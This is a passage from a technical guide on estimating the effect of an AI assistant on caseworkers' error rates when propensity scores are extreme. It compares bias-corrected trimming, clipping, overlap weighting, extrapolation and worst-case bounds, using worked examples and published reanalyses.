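To estimate the derivatives, the auditor regresses $B$ on a polynomial in $A$ of degree $K$, using all the cases, including the trimmed ones. Ma and colleagues write the polynomial in Legendre form, which rearranges the ordinary powers to make the computation more stable. With $K=3$ and $k=1$, the slope is the coefficient on $A$ in a regression of $B$ on $A$, $A^2$, $A^3$ and a constant. This regression is unweighted, so no claim has a weight of 50 in it.

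The estimator also normalises the weights by dividing each weighted sum of residuals by the average weight. Trimming removes some of the weight as well as some of the residuals, so the denominators need the same correction. The ATE therefore uses four averages.

| Average | $B$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$: residuals with AI | $Z(Y-\hat\mu_1(X))$ | $\hat e(X)$ |
| $\alpha_2$: weights with AI | $Z$ | $\hat e(X)$ |
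| $\alpha_3$: residuals without AI | $(1-Z)(Y-\hat\mu_0(X))$ | $1-\hat e(X)$ |
| $\alpha_4$: weights without AI | $1-Z$ | $1-\hat e(X)$ |

The estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{DR-BC}}=E_n\big[\hat\mu_1(X)-\hat\mu_0(X)\big]+\frac{\hat\alpha_1(h)}{\hat\alpha_2(h)}-\frac{\hat\alpha_3(h)}{\hat\alpha_4(h)}.$$

If the propensity model is right, the mean of $Z$ at score $a$ is $a$, so the slope for $\alpha_2$ is exactly 1 and the correction restores the share of the population that trimming removed. If only the regression is right, $\alpha_2$ may be wrong, but this doesn't matter because $\alpha_1$ is zero on average.

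The standard error comes from the *influence function*, which measures how far each case moves the estimate. For one average with $k=1$, case $i$ contributes

$$\omega_i=\frac{B_i}{A_i}\mathbf 1\{A_i\ge h\}+\mathbf 1\{A_i<h\}\,\xi'(0)+P(A<h)\,\psi_i+\phi_i,$$

where $\psi_i$ is the case's influence on the estimated slope and $\phi_i$ its influence through the fitted propensity and outcome models. The auditor combines the four contributions with the usual rule for ratios, adds the regression part, takes the standard deviation across cases and divides by $\sqrt n$. Leaving out $\psi_i$ would treat the correction as known.

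Ma and colleagues recommend $h=0.05$, $k=1$ and $K=3$. In their simulations, corrections of second or higher order made the estimates worse, because a cubic estimates the curve's higher derivatives only roughly.

### Evenly spread scores

Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the propensity model is right, and the regression's predictions with AI are 0.10 too low at every score. The true value of the residual term is then 0.100. Trimming at 0.05 removes a twentieth of it, leaving 0.095. The curve is the straight line $\xi(a)=0.10a$, which has a slope of 0.10, so the correction adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and brings the total back to 0.100.

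Normalising would have done the same job here without any correction. The trimmed weights average 0.95, and 0.095/0.95 is also 0.100, because normalising gives the trimmed cases the average mistake of the others. The correction adds something only when the mistake changes as scores approach zero. Suppose it falls steadily from 0.20 at a score of 0 to nothing at a score of 1. The true term is still 0.100, but trimming leaves 0.090 and normalising brings that only to 0.095. The curve is now $0.20a-0.20a^2$, its slope at zero is 0.20, and the correction of 0.010 brings the total to 0.100. (Unrounded, it overshoots by 0.00025, which a second-order term would remove.)

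In a harder case, the regression is 0.10 too low as before, except for scores under 0.02, where it is 0.50 too low. The true term rises to 0.108. Trimming removes 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.013 of it, but the cubic's slope at zero is 0.092 and the correction is 0.0046, about a third of what trimming removed.

| Regression's mistake with AI | True term | Trimmed | Trimmed and normalised | DR-BC |
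|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 at every score | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Falls from 0.20 to 0 as the score rises | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 0.10, but 0.50 below a score of 0.02 | 0.108 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The correction in the last row is slightly smaller than the 0.005 in the first, even though the regression is worse, because the published formula does not force the fitted cubic through zero. Extra errors at scores just above zero raise the left-hand end of the cubic, so it climbs less steeply from there. With evenly spread scores, extra errors among AI cases with scores below about 0.14 lower the estimated slope.

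The correction is also noisy. With 10,000 cases and a bad outcome in about 20% of them, the slope of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.08. The correction raises the standard error of the residual term from about 0.0069 to about 0.0083. This increase is modest compared with the untrimmed term, which has infinite variance when scores are spread evenly down to zero.

In the last row of the table, the estimate is too low by about one standard error with 10,000 cases, so a 95% interval for the residual term would contain the true value about 83% of the time. With 100,000 cases, it would do so only about 11% of the time, because the interval is narrower but the estimate is still too low by the same amount.

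### The benefits office again

The office has only three scores, 0.02, 0.50 and 0.90, and a cubic needs at least four. The auditor could instead fit a quadratic, which passes exactly through the three average values of $B$. These averages are 0.0028 at 0.02 and zero at the other two scores, because the regression is wrong only about complex claims. The fitted curve is positive at a score of zero, where its slope is −0.009. A fifth of the claims lie below the threshold, so the correction is −0.2 points, but the missing part is +2.8 points.

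DR-BC would therefore estimate that the assistant cuts errors by 4.2 points, when the true reduction is 1.2 points. If the auditor forced a cubic through zero as well as the three points, the correction would be 3.0 points, close to the truth. But the correction would then depend on the same 40 complex claims, each with an effective weight of about 53, so the precision gained by trimming would be lost.

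DR-BC suits records in which scores thin out gradually towards zero and the regression's errors also change gradually. In their April 2026 slides, Ma and colleagues call the method "at worst harmless". That is fair when few scores are extreme, because there is almost nothing to correct, but it does not hold for an office that sorts its work into a few kinds of claim and uses the AI very differently on each.

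Smoothness is also a strong assumption for AI deployments. Staff may follow an unwritten rule about which cases to keep away from the tool, and cases just on either side of it may differ sharply. Very few cases with AI have scores that low, so the records can't show whether the curve is smooth there. An auditor who doubts that it is can instead use Ma, Huang and Namkoong's worst-case bounds on the bias from trimming, which require her to state her assumptions about extrapolation.

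The method does not cover structural non-overlap. Sasaki and Ura assume that no group of cases has $A$ equal to zero, because otherwise the average of $B/A$ does not exist. The formula's output does not show when this assumption fails. If a rule bars the assistant from appeals, a logistic regression may still give appeals a score of 0.001. DR-BC then counts them in the share below the threshold and multiplies that share by a slope estimated only from other claims. The result looks like an estimate for the whole office, although nobody has ever decided an appeal with the assistant.

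### Coverage in simulations

The main evidence for DR-BC is the simulation in which plain trimming lost its double robustness. Ma and colleagues report the coverage of 95% intervals at each trimming threshold in their draft of 10 April 2026.

| Threshold $h$ | Outcome model wrong, trimming only | Outcome model wrong, DR-BC | Propensity model wrong, DR-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.6% |
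| 0.01 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.025 | 87.9% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.05 | 71.1% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| 0.10 | 33.8% | 94.8% | 95.0% |

With the correction, coverage stays between 94% and 95% at every threshold above zero, whichever model is wrong. The estimates are also closer to the truth. When the outcome model is wrong, the typical error at $h=0.05$ is 0.079 with DR-BC, 0.127 with trimming alone, and 0.158 with no trimming.

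The untrimmed estimator did so badly with poor overlap in the simulation by Yang and colleagues that it is easy to beat. DR-BC restores double robustness, which is useful mainly because DR-BC also reduces the variance.

The simulation also favors the method because Ma and colleagues generate scores and outcomes from smooth formulas, with four characteristics drawn from bell-shaped distributions. The mean of $B$ therefore changes smoothly as the score nears the boundary, as the correction requires. They did not test a sudden change in the regression's error near zero. When both models were wrong, every estimator they tried was inconsistent.

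### Two households and a change of sign

In one application, Ma and colleagues study 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer. People who join a plan may already be more inclined to save, so they compare households whose employers offer a plan with households whose employers do not. The offer serves as an *instrument*, a source of variation in joining that the households did not choose. The propensity score here is the probability of being offered a plan, given income, age, marital status and family size. They estimate the effect of joining on people who join only if their employer offers a plan.

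In a 1991 survey of 9,910 households, the untrimmed DR estimate is that joining a plan lowers net financial assets by $13,042 (standard error $16,223), while the DR-BC estimate is that it raises them by $8,864 (standard error $2,471). Almost all of the difference comes from two households without access to a plan. Their propensity scores were 0.990 and 0.968, so their weights were 98 and 31, compared with a typical weight of about 1.5.

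The correction can hardly have mattered, because only seven households (0.07% of the sample) had scores above 0.95. For the correction to move the estimated effect of being offered a plan by $1,000, the slope at the boundary would have to be about $1.4 million. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the precision in this application comes mainly from trimming, and that the correction mostly keeps the estimate aimed at the original estimand. The change of sign is therefore evidence that two households can ruin an estimate, but it is not much evidence of how well the polynomial works.

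The two weights may also have been too large to begin with. If the propensity scores of those seven households were right, the expected number without access to a plan would be about 0.2. Two lacked access, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The propensity model probably overstated the chance that households like these were offered a plan. If so, the estimate relies on the outcome regression, and Ma and colleagues cannot confirm that the regression is right. Their main evidence that $8,864 is closer to the truth is that it agrees with earlier studies.

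For total wealth, the estimate changes from −$12,715 to $6,514. The slides describe both results as significant, but the standard error for total wealth is $4,286, so the 95% interval runs from about −$1,900 to $14,900 and includes zero. When the sample is restricted to households with incomes between $10,000 and $200,000, standard errors fall by a factor of only 1.35 to 1.70, compared with 6.6 for net financial assets in the full sample.

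### Test scores, where the correction does more work

The reanalysis of young children's test scores depends much more on the polynomial. Ma and colleagues estimate the test-score gap between Black and White children at 9 and 24 months, adjusting for family background and for which interviewer tested the child. They treat race as the "treatment" only for calculation and interpret the result as an adjusted comparison. Some interviewers tested almost only children of one race, which pushes many propensity scores towards 0 or 1.

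At 24 months, the untrimmed estimate is a gap of 0.306 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.072. DR-BC gives 0.175, with a standard error of 0.025. At 9 months, DR-BC reduces the standard error from 0.027 to 0.015.

Few children have extreme weights, but the correction multiplies the slope by the share of all children below the threshold. According to the slides, 36 Black children and 1,675 White children had scores under 0.05, a total of 1,711 out of 5,187 children, or 33%. The term for Black children's scores therefore depends on a slope at zero for a third of the population, and only the 36 Black children in that group contribute a residual to it.

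Ma and colleagues warn in the same slides that the estimate depends more on the polynomial once trimming affects over 30% of cases, and that checking the scores is then essential. Their own application is past that point, measured by the share that enters the formula. They also cite the original study as finding a gap of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations at age two. The untrimmed estimate falls inside that range and the DR-BC estimate just below it. The true gap is unknown, so this doesn't show that DR-BC is wrong. But the small standard error is not reassuring by itself, because it accounts for noise in the slope but not for a curve that a cubic fits badly.

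The remaining applications use difference-in-differences, and the largest of them, on Medicaid and mortality, comes up again in the section on staggered rollouts.

### Do the recommended settings satisfy the theory?

The theorem behind the standard errors requires the threshold $h$ to shrink as the number of cases $n$ grows. It must shrink fast enough that $n h^{2k}$ stays bounded, which keeps the leftover bias small, but slowly enough that $n h^4$ grows without limit, which keeps the variance under control.

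The recommended first-order correction has $k=1$, which makes these requirements contradictory. If $nh^2$ stays bounded while $h$ shrinks, then $nh^4=nh^2\times h^2$ shrinks to zero instead of growing. Ma and colleagues concede in an appendix that the permitted range for $h$ is "asymptotically empty" when $k=1$. They add that a range may exist in a finite sample if certain constants are favourable, but nobody can estimate those constants from the data. With 10,000 cases and $h=0.05$, $nh^2$ is 25 and $nh^4$ is 0.06. If the threshold stays at 0.05, $nh^2$ reaches 250 with 100,000 cases and keeps growing as the sample grows.

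A correction of third order or higher can meet the requirements and allows thresholds between roughly $n^{-1/4}$ and $n^{-1/6}$, or 0.10 and 0.22 with 10,000 cases if the constants are all 1. Sasaki and Ura reached the same conclusion for IPW in 2017, with conditions that require at least three correction terms. But Ma and colleagues advise against higher orders because of their simulations, so the settings they recommend are supported by simulations and examples instead of the theorem.

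The gap matters little if the curve is smooth. In the example where the mistake falls steadily from 0.20 to zero, the leftover bias of 0.00025 would equal one standard error only with about 10 million cases. The gap matters a great deal where the mistake jumps, since coverage there is 11% with 100,000 cases. Large caseloads are common in AI deployments, and an auditor with a million cases should worry more about a fixed threshold than one with 5,000. Ma and colleagues describe finding a data-driven rule for choosing $h$ as an open problem.

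### An independent test of a related method

Independent researchers do not seem to have tested DR-BC yet, but *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (Orihara, Komukai and Li, 2026) tests a related method that Ma and Wang devised for IPW. That method trims extreme cases and corrects the bias by extrapolating from outcomes near the boundary. It bases the correction only on cases in the tail, and it has no outcome regression to make the correction smaller.

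In a simulation by Orihara and colleagues, about a fifth of the cases received the treatment, overlap was poor and the true effect was 0.75. With 500 cases, the bias-corrected trimmed estimate had a bias of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for plain IPW. With 2,000 cases, the biases were 0.35 and 0.19. The corrected estimate's 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 500 cases and 86% with 2,000. Its estimates varied less than those of plain IPW, so its typical error was still lower overall. Orihara and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from having too few cases in the tails to fit the extrapolation. They also adapted code that Ma and Wang wrote for a different estimand, the effect on treated cases, which may have affected the results.

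The same instability appeared in data on smoking and lung function in 439 young people, 65 of whom smoked. The corrected estimate was −0.57 litres of exhaled air, compared with −0.18 for plain IPW and between −0.04 and −0.20 for the other methods. Children under nine had already been excluded because none of them smoked. An auditor should likewise remove cases of structural non-overlap before estimating anything, and disclose the removal.

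DR-BC has two advantages over Ma and Wang's method. It extrapolates residuals, which are small if the regression is good, and it uses the whole range of scores. But using the whole range can also make its slope inaccurate for scores close to zero.

### Running it on an AI deployment

DR-BC does not seem to have a public software package yet. CRAN's *Doubly Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, the entry for an R package documented on Sant'Anna's website, describes only the standard estimators. The nearest tool is `robustate`, a Stata command for corrected IPW from Sasaki and Ura's (2022) *Average treatment effect estimates robust to the "limited overlap" problem*. It takes the outcome, the treatment and the recorded characteristics, trims gradually below a default threshold of 0.1 and fits a polynomial of degree 4. It has no outcome regression to compensate for a wrong propensity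 model.

In Sasaki and Ura's own simulations with 200 cases and the worst overlap, `robustate` cut the typical error from 0.83 to 0.19, with 93% coverage. But on a version of the heart-catheter data, it estimated an increase in deaths within 30 days of 10.4 percentage points, compared with 5.3 from plain IPW. Sasaki and Ura cite the narrower interval as an advantage. Orihara and colleagues adjusted for more characteristics of the same 5,735 patients and got between 4.6 and 5.9 points from every method they tried. The correction nearly doubled the IPW estimate, and that difference needs to be explained before anyone relies on the corrected result.

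An auditor can program DR-BC by hand with little more than a cubic regression. To estimate the effect of caseworkers opening an assistant, the auditor would proceed as follows.

1. List the kinds of case that could never go through the AI, or always did, and remove them. State in the estimand that the result does not cover them.
2. Fit the propensity model and the two outcome models. Ma and colleagues use logistic and linear regression and verify their technical conditions for simple models of this kind, so the standard error has less support if she uses flexible machine learning.
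3. Calculate $A$ and $B$ for each of the four averages. Count all the cases with $A$ below 0.05, whether staff used the AI on them or not, and count separately those that contribute a residual.
4. For each average, compute the trimmed mean, regress $B$ on $A$, $A^2$ and $A^3$ over all cases, and add the coefficient on $A$ times the share of cases below the threshold.
5. Combine the four averages with the regression part, and compute the standard error from the influence function. If each caseworker decides many cases, cluster the standard error by caseworker.
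6. Plot the average of $B$ in narrow bands of $A$ near zero, with the fitted cubic on top. A cubic that clearly misses zero at the left-hand end means that both models may be wrong or that the cubic fits badly.
7. Report the untrimmed estimate, the trimmed estimate and the size of the correction next to the final figure.

The more cases counted in step 3, the more the result depends on extrapolation. If 0.1% of cases lie below the threshold, the correction is tiny and DR-BC is close to ordinary trimming. If a third do, the estimate for those cases comes from the slope of a fitted curve, and the auditor should explain this plainly to managers.

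Finally, the auditor repeats the whole calculation for thresholds $h$ from 0 to 0.10 and plots the estimates and their intervals against $h$. In the applications by Ma and colleagues, the estimate typically changes a lot between $h=0$ and about 0.02 or 0.03, then levels off. They attribute the early change to removing a few cases with extreme weights, and take the stability from 0.03 to 0.10 as a sign that the polynomial is adequate. They advise caution if the estimate keeps drifting over that range.

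A drifting plot is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but a flat plot is weaker evidence in its favour. In the example where the regression's mistake jumps to 0.50 at scores below 0.02, DR-BC gives 0.108 with no trimming, 0.104 at $h=0.01$, 0.100 at 0.02 and 0.099 at 0.10. The plot drops early and then stays flat, as in the applications, but here the value at $h=0$ is correct. An auditor who sees this pattern should find the cases that caused the early drop and ask the staff who handled them why they used the AI on those cases and almost never on others like them.

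## Other ways to handle extreme scores, and how to choose

DR-BC drops the heaviest weights and then estimates what they would have contributed. *Clipping* keeps every case and caps the weights. It raises any propensity score below a threshold to that threshold, so a threshold of 0.05 allows no weight above 20. Dorn (2025, revised September 2026) shows how to choose the threshold so that ordinary confidence intervals for the ATE can remain valid in large samples, even when overlap is very weak.

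### Capping the weights

The clipped DR estimator is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{clip}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\{\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)+\frac{Z_i\,(Y_i-\hat\mu_1(X_i))}{\max\{\hat e(X_i),\,b_1\}}-\frac{(1-Z_i)\,(Y_i-\hat\mu_0(X_i))}{\max\{1-\hat e(X_i),\,b_0\}}\right\}.$$

This formula differs from the untrimmed one only in its denominators. The auditor cross-fits both models as before and sets one threshold, $b_1$, for cases handled with the AI and another, $b_0$, for the rest.

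At the benefits office, a threshold of 0.05 cuts the weight on the 40 complex claims decided with AI from 50 to 20. With the faulty regression, the residuals for these claims still sum to 5.6 errors, so the correction falls from 280 errors to 112, or from 2.8 percentage points to 1.1. The estimated reduction in errors is 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.0. Residual trimming gave an estimate of 4.0 points, and the true reduction is 1.2 points.

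Dorn splits the remaining bias according to whether a case's true score lies above or below the threshold. With $\bar e=\max\{\hat e,b\}$, the bias in the average outcome with AI is

$$\underbrace{E\!\left[(\hat\mu_1-\mu_1)\,\frac{\bar e-e}{\bar e}\,\mathbf 1\{e\ge b\}\right]}_{\text{unclipped region}}+\underbrace{E\!\left[(\hat\mu_1-\mu_1)\left(1-\frac{e}{\bar e}\right)\mathbf 1\{e<b\}\right]}_{\text{clipped region}}.$$

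In the unclipped region, the bias is the product of the propensity and regression errors, so an accurate propensity model makes it small. In the clipped region, even perfect propensity scores don't help because clipping replaces them, so the bias depends on the regression, as it did with residual trimming. For complex claims in the office, $1-0.02/0.05$ is 0.6, so the bias is 0.2 × 0.6 × 14 = 1.7 points, which is the whole gap between 2.9 and 1.2.

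### Choosing the threshold without outcomes

A higher threshold reduces the bias in the unclipped region, because the weights that multiply the errors are smaller, but it moves more cases into the clipped region. Dorn sets the threshold where a rough bound on the total bias meets a rough standard error:

$$\hat b=\sup\Big\{b>0:\ \underbrace{\sqrt{S(b)/n}}_{\text{standard error}}\ \ge\ \underbrace{b^2\,S(b)}_{\text{unclipped bias}}+\underbrace{b\times\text{share of cases with }\hat e\le b}_{\text{clipped bias}}\Big\},\qquad S(b)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{Z_i}{\max\{\hat e(X_i),b\}^2}.$$

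As $b$ rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they cross once. The formula uses only propensity scores and the record of who used the AI, so the auditor can set the threshold before seeing any outcomes.

For the claims decided with AI, the two sides cross at 0.0495, or about 0.05. For the claims decided without AI, they cross at 0.067. The rule clips none of these claims, because every claim has at least a 0.10 probability of being decided without AI.

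The threshold falls as the caseload grows. With 100,000 claims in the same proportions, it would be 0.023, and the estimate would be a 1.6-point reduction. Above about 156,000 claims, the threshold would drop below 0.02 and clip nothing.

The bound assumes that each model is off by no more than the threshold when outcomes are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. For complex claims, this allows an error of about 2.5 percentage points, but the faulty regression is off by 14. The clipped interval would therefore contain the true ATE only about 63% of the time with 10,000 claims and 88% with 100,000.

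The rule sets the threshold automatically only after the auditor has decided how far to trust her regression. If she expects a worse regression and allows for an error of $n^{-1/5}$, which is 0.16 with 10,000 cases, the threshold in the office becomes 0.019. That threshold clips nothing, so she gets the untrimmed estimate of 1.2 points again, with its standard error of 1.8.

### How well the intervals perform

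Dorn tested the method on simulated data with a tail parameter of 1.8, just inside the very weak range. He estimated the average outcome if every case were treated, which is one of the two averages compared in an ATE. He fitted both models with smooth curves and used the $n^{-1/5}$ version of the rule. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals over 5,000 simulations.

| Cases | Clipped DR | Residual trimming, same threshold | Keeping only scores from 0.1 to 0.9 |
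|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 66.0% |
| 10,000 | 93.5% | 91.7% | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 95.3% | 93.6% | 0.0% |

The intervals in the last column are reasonable for the cases that the 0.1 rule keeps, but they miss the effect for all cases, which was the quantity of interest. Clipping's estimates were only about 10% more spread out, at most, than those from the fixed rule.

Performance was worse when more scores lay near zero. With a tail parameter of 1.4, the coverage of clipped DR was 79% with 1,000 cases, 82% with 10,000 and 87% with 100,000. Unlike in the office's complex claims, the outcome in these simulations was also a straight-line function of the propensity score, which is easy to learn from the better-supported cases and extend to the others.

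The theory has the same requirement. When the tail parameter is above 2, each model's largest error only needs to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 with 10,000 cases. Below 2, the required rate tightens towards $n^{-1/3}$, or about 0.05. Dorn proves that if the models miss the required rates under very weak overlap, coverage can drop to zero whatever the threshold. The regression is also hardest to learn where few cases went through the AI, which is where clipping depends on it.

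### The heart-catheter patients

Dorn applied the method to data on 5,735 hospital patients that several earlier studies had also used. The 0.1 rule discards 18% of them, nearly all because they were unlikely to receive a catheter. Among the remaining patients, the catheter raises the 30-day death rate by an estimated 5.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. Adaptive clipping used thresholds of 0.068 and 0.09, kept every patient, and gave an estimated increase of 6.1 points, with a standard error of 1.8.

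The bias from dropping cases is the share dropped times the gap in effects between the dropped and the kept. The two estimates imply an effect of 7.4 points among the discarded patients, so the gap is 1.6 points and dropping 18% of patients gives a bias of 0.3 points. Dorn reads this as a reassuring check on the 0.1 rule, but it is a weak one because the 7.4 estimate has a standard error of 6.4. The effect on the discarded patients could be a large harm or a modest benefit, and dropping them changes the ATE little mainly because they are fewer than a fifth of the total.

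The same check would have been informative in the office. Case trimming gives a 4.0-point reduction in errors and clipping gives 2.9, which implies that the assistant raises errors on complex claims by 1.6 points. The true increase is 10 points, but even the smaller estimate would give an auditor who had assumed that the assistant helps everywhere a reason to look again.

### Weighting towards cases that could go either way

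*Overlap weighting* gives each case a weight equal to the probability of the treatment it did *not* receive, which is $1-e(X)$ for cases with the AI and $e(X)$ for the rest. No weight can exceed 1. The price is a different estimand,

$$\tau_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{E[\,e(X)(1-e(X))\,\tau(X)\,]}{E[\,e(X)(1-e(X))\,]},$$

in which a case counts most when its score is 0.5 and hardly at all when its score is near 0 or 1.

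In the office, the middling claims carry 71% of the weight, the simple ones 26% and the complex ones 3%. The estimate is a 3.6-point reduction with a standard error of 1.0, which is correct for this mixture of claims and three times the ATE. Ordinary least squares gave the same figure earlier under the assumption of a uniform effect. The two match because a regression that adjusts for the propensity score estimates the overlap-weighted effect, whether or not the analyst intends it, as Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use*, a guide for epidemiologists.

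Lu and colleagues defend the estimand because, among schemes of this type, it gives the smallest variance in large samples and, with a logistic propensity model, balances the averages of all recorded characteristics exactly. They also argue that evidence is most useful for patients "on the fence" between two treatments, as in a randomised trial. This argument needs care when applied to offices, because a score of 0.5 may mean that every caseworker is unsure whether to use the assistant on a claim, or that half of them always use it and half never do.

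Overlap weighting depends heavily on the propensity model. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, with poor overlap and 40% treated, entering one variable in the wrong form gave a bias of −0.74 for overlap weighting and −1.06 for IPW, when the true effect was 1. Both biases are too large to accept. Adding an outcome regression to the overlap weights makes the estimate doubly robust again.

The population that overlap weights describe can also shift as use of the AI spreads. Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights*, simulated a treatment whose average effect on everyone was 54.75. The overlap-weighted effect was 69.87 when 17% of cases received the treatment and 38.79 when 83% did, although the treatment worked identically in both. An auditor who uses overlap weights two years in a row could therefore report that a tool had become much less effective when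 the only change was that more staff were using it.

### Working back to the whole caseload

Orihara and colleagues use estimates like these to extrapolate to the ATE. They weight each kind of case by $\{e(X)(1-e(X))\}^{\beta}$, so $\beta=1$ gives the overlap-weighted effect and $\beta=0$ gives the ATE. The analyst estimates the effect at several values of $\beta$ above zero, where the weights are less extreme, fits a polynomial to the results, and uses its value at $\beta=0$ as the ATE estimate. They call the method polynomial approximation and extrapolation to the target estimand, or PET.

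In the office, the estimated reductions at $\beta$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 2.2, 2.9 and 3.3 points. A straight line fitted to them gives 1.7 at $\beta$ = 0, and a quadratic gives 1.3, which is very close to the truth. This method doesn't use an outcome regression, so the faulty one doesn't affect the estimates.

The standard error of the quadratic estimate, however, is 1.7 points, barely below the 1.8 for untrimmed DR. Extrapolating to zero magnifies small differences between the three estimates, and those differences come from the 40 complex claims. These claims have a combined weight of 19.6% in the final estimate, compared with 20% in the ATE. The straight line gives them less weight, which reduces its standard error to 1.5 but puts its estimate further from the truth. Orihara and colleagues acknowledge that PET still extrapolates, but its advantage is that the auditor can plot the single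 curve it follows. They report better accuracy and intervals than IPW in simulations with limited overlap, and they offer a doubly robust version.

### Intervals that widen where overlap is thin

The methods so far return one number with a standard error. Ma, Huang and Namkoong split the ATE into a well-supported part and the rest, as described earlier, and handle each part separately. They compute an ordinary confidence interval for the well-supported part. For the rest, they find the widest range of effects consistent with a *smoothness limit* $L$, which means the expected outcome cannot change by more than $L$ for each unit of distance between two cases' recorded characteristics. They compute each part at 97.5% confidence, then add the two lower ends and the two upper ends to get the combined interval.

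Nobody knows $L$, so the analyst raises it until the conclusion fails and then asks whether a limit that high is plausible. To judge plausibility, Ma, Huang and Namkoong measure how steeply the fitted regression changes between pairs of cases in the well-supported region and take a high percentile of those slopes. They tested the method on 539 people from a Pennsylvania experiment with re-employment bonuses, resampled to create poor overlap. Trimmed intervals overstated the effect and did not contain the experimental estimate, while the worst-case interval for the poorly supported people contained their true effect even with $L$ set at the 80th percentile of the slopes.

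Suppose the office's auditor sets aside the 40 complex claims decided with AI and assumes a limit on how much the error rate can change between neighbouring kinds of claim. With AI, the rate rises from 6% on simple claims to 16% on middling ones. If she takes that 10-point rise as the limit, the rate on complex claims lies between 6% and 26%, and the overall reduction in the error rate is between 4.0 and 8.0 points. Sampling error adds about 2 points at each end, but the interval still excludes the true reduction of 1.2 points because the rate actually rises 24 points from middling to complex claims.

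Trying several values of $L$ is more useful here than trusting one. The overall gain disappears only if the error rate rises by 30 points from middling to complex claims, three times the earlier increase. A manager who knows the work can judge whether that is believable, and the 40 claims she set aside also help to judge it. If the true error rate were 26%, 16 or more errors in 40 claims would occur about 4% of the time.

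*Worst-case bounds* drop the smoothness limit and use only the fact that an error rate lies between 0% and 100%. On complex claims, where 30% go wrong without AI, the effect of the assistant could then be anything from a 30-point reduction to a 70-point increase. The overall effect is

$$0.8\times(-4)+0.2\times(-30)=-9.2\qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.8\times(-4)+0.2\times 70=+10.8,$$

before allowing for sampling error. For a yes-or-no outcome with one missing comparison, the width is always the share of cases affected, here 20 points. Bounds this wide seldom settle anything, but modest assumptions narrow them. If everyone agrees that the assistant could not get more than half of complex claims wrong, the upper end falls to +0.8. For an outcome with no natural limit, such as cost, the bounds don't exist until somebody supplies one.

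| Method | Claims described | Effect on error rate (points) | Standard error | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR, untrimmed | All | −1.2 | 1.8 | 40 claims |
| DR, clipped at 0.05 | All | −2.9 | 1.0 | The regression, for complex claims |
| PET, quadratic | All | −1.3 | 1.7 | A smooth curve in $\beta$, and 40 claims |
| Overlap weighting | Mostly middling | −3.6 | 1.0 | The propensity model |
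| Smoothness limit of 10 points | All | −8.0 to −4.0 | | The limit |
| Worst-case bounds | All | −9.2 to +10.8 | | Nothing about complex claims with AI |

The true ATE is −1.2.

### Should the auditor change the question?

Yang and colleagues advise analysts with a severe lack of overlap to switch to a population with enough overlap. Their simulation illustrated why: the DR estimator gives the least protection when overlap is poor, which is when analysts most want it. Among their fibroid patients, overlap weighting gave a difference of 3.55 points, close to the estimate from trimming at 0.1. They concluded that the choice of population needed careful thought.

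Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues object that this answers a different question, with analysts settling for an effect they can estimate instead of the one they wanted. Reweighted effects can be hard to connect to any policy, and some regression coefficients give negative weight to part of the population. The same researchers propose DR-BC, which keeps the original target. Dorn objects that an analyst who reports a trimmed estimate as a stand-in for the ATE is assuming, without saying so, that the discarded cases respond much like the others. Clipping offers an easy way to test that assumption.

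The two camps disagree less than their main claims suggest. Yang and colleagues accept that an analyst may be unwilling to change the target, and in that case suggest IPW with weights calibrated to balance the recorded characteristics, or a flexible outcome model. Dorn says that nothing in his paper counts against overlap-weighted estimands when they are what the researcher wants to know. Lu and colleagues recommend overlap weighting as a second analysis even when the ATE is the main target, because a large difference between the two estimates points to poor overlap or to treatment effects that vary.

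Researchers still disagree about how far to trust a model in the region where few cases went through the AI. Yang and colleagues compared their recommended methods with untrimmed DR, so their simulations aren't evidence against clipping or DR-BC. But the simulations that favour clipping and DR-BC use smooth relationships between scores and outcomes, and staff may well break that pattern when they steer particular kinds of case away from an AI system.

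An auditor therefore has reason to doubt any narrow interval for the whole caseload, but changing the target would leave out the cases where harm is most likely. In the office, only the methods that gave the 40 claims their full weight came close to the ATE, and their standard errors were larger than the effect.

### Choosing by what the audit is for

The office's three populations of interest give very different answers, and they are not equally hard to measure.

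| Decision | Effect needed | Office's true figure | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the AI compulsory | On all cases | −1.2 | Clipped DR, or DR-BC if scores thin out gradually, next to untrimmed DR |
| Keep it for the cases it handles now | On cases handled with AI | −3.9 | DR for that group, often with no trimming |
| Nudge staff to use it slightly more or less | On marginal cases | −3.6 | Overlap weighting |
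| Allow it where a rule now forbids it | On the barred cases | No comparison on record | Worst-case bounds, then a trial |

A question about the cases now served needs a comparison only for cases that went through the AI. Each of those cases has a weight of 1, and each of the others has a weight of $e(X)/(1-e(X))$, which is 9 for simple claims, 1 for middling claims and 0.02 for complex claims. The 40 troublesome claims then make up 0.7% of the group instead of a fifth, and the standard error is 1.1 points without any trimming. Scores near 1 are the danger here, because staff almost never decided such cases unaided.

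*All cases.* The ATE also includes the effect on the 4,360 claims that caseworkers decided without the assistant, a 2.3-point increase in errors. Its standard error is 3.6 points, almost all of which comes from the 40 complex claims. If the clipped, trimmed and untrimmed estimates differ as much as they do here, the auditor should report all of them, with bounds, and say that the records are not enough to determine the effect.

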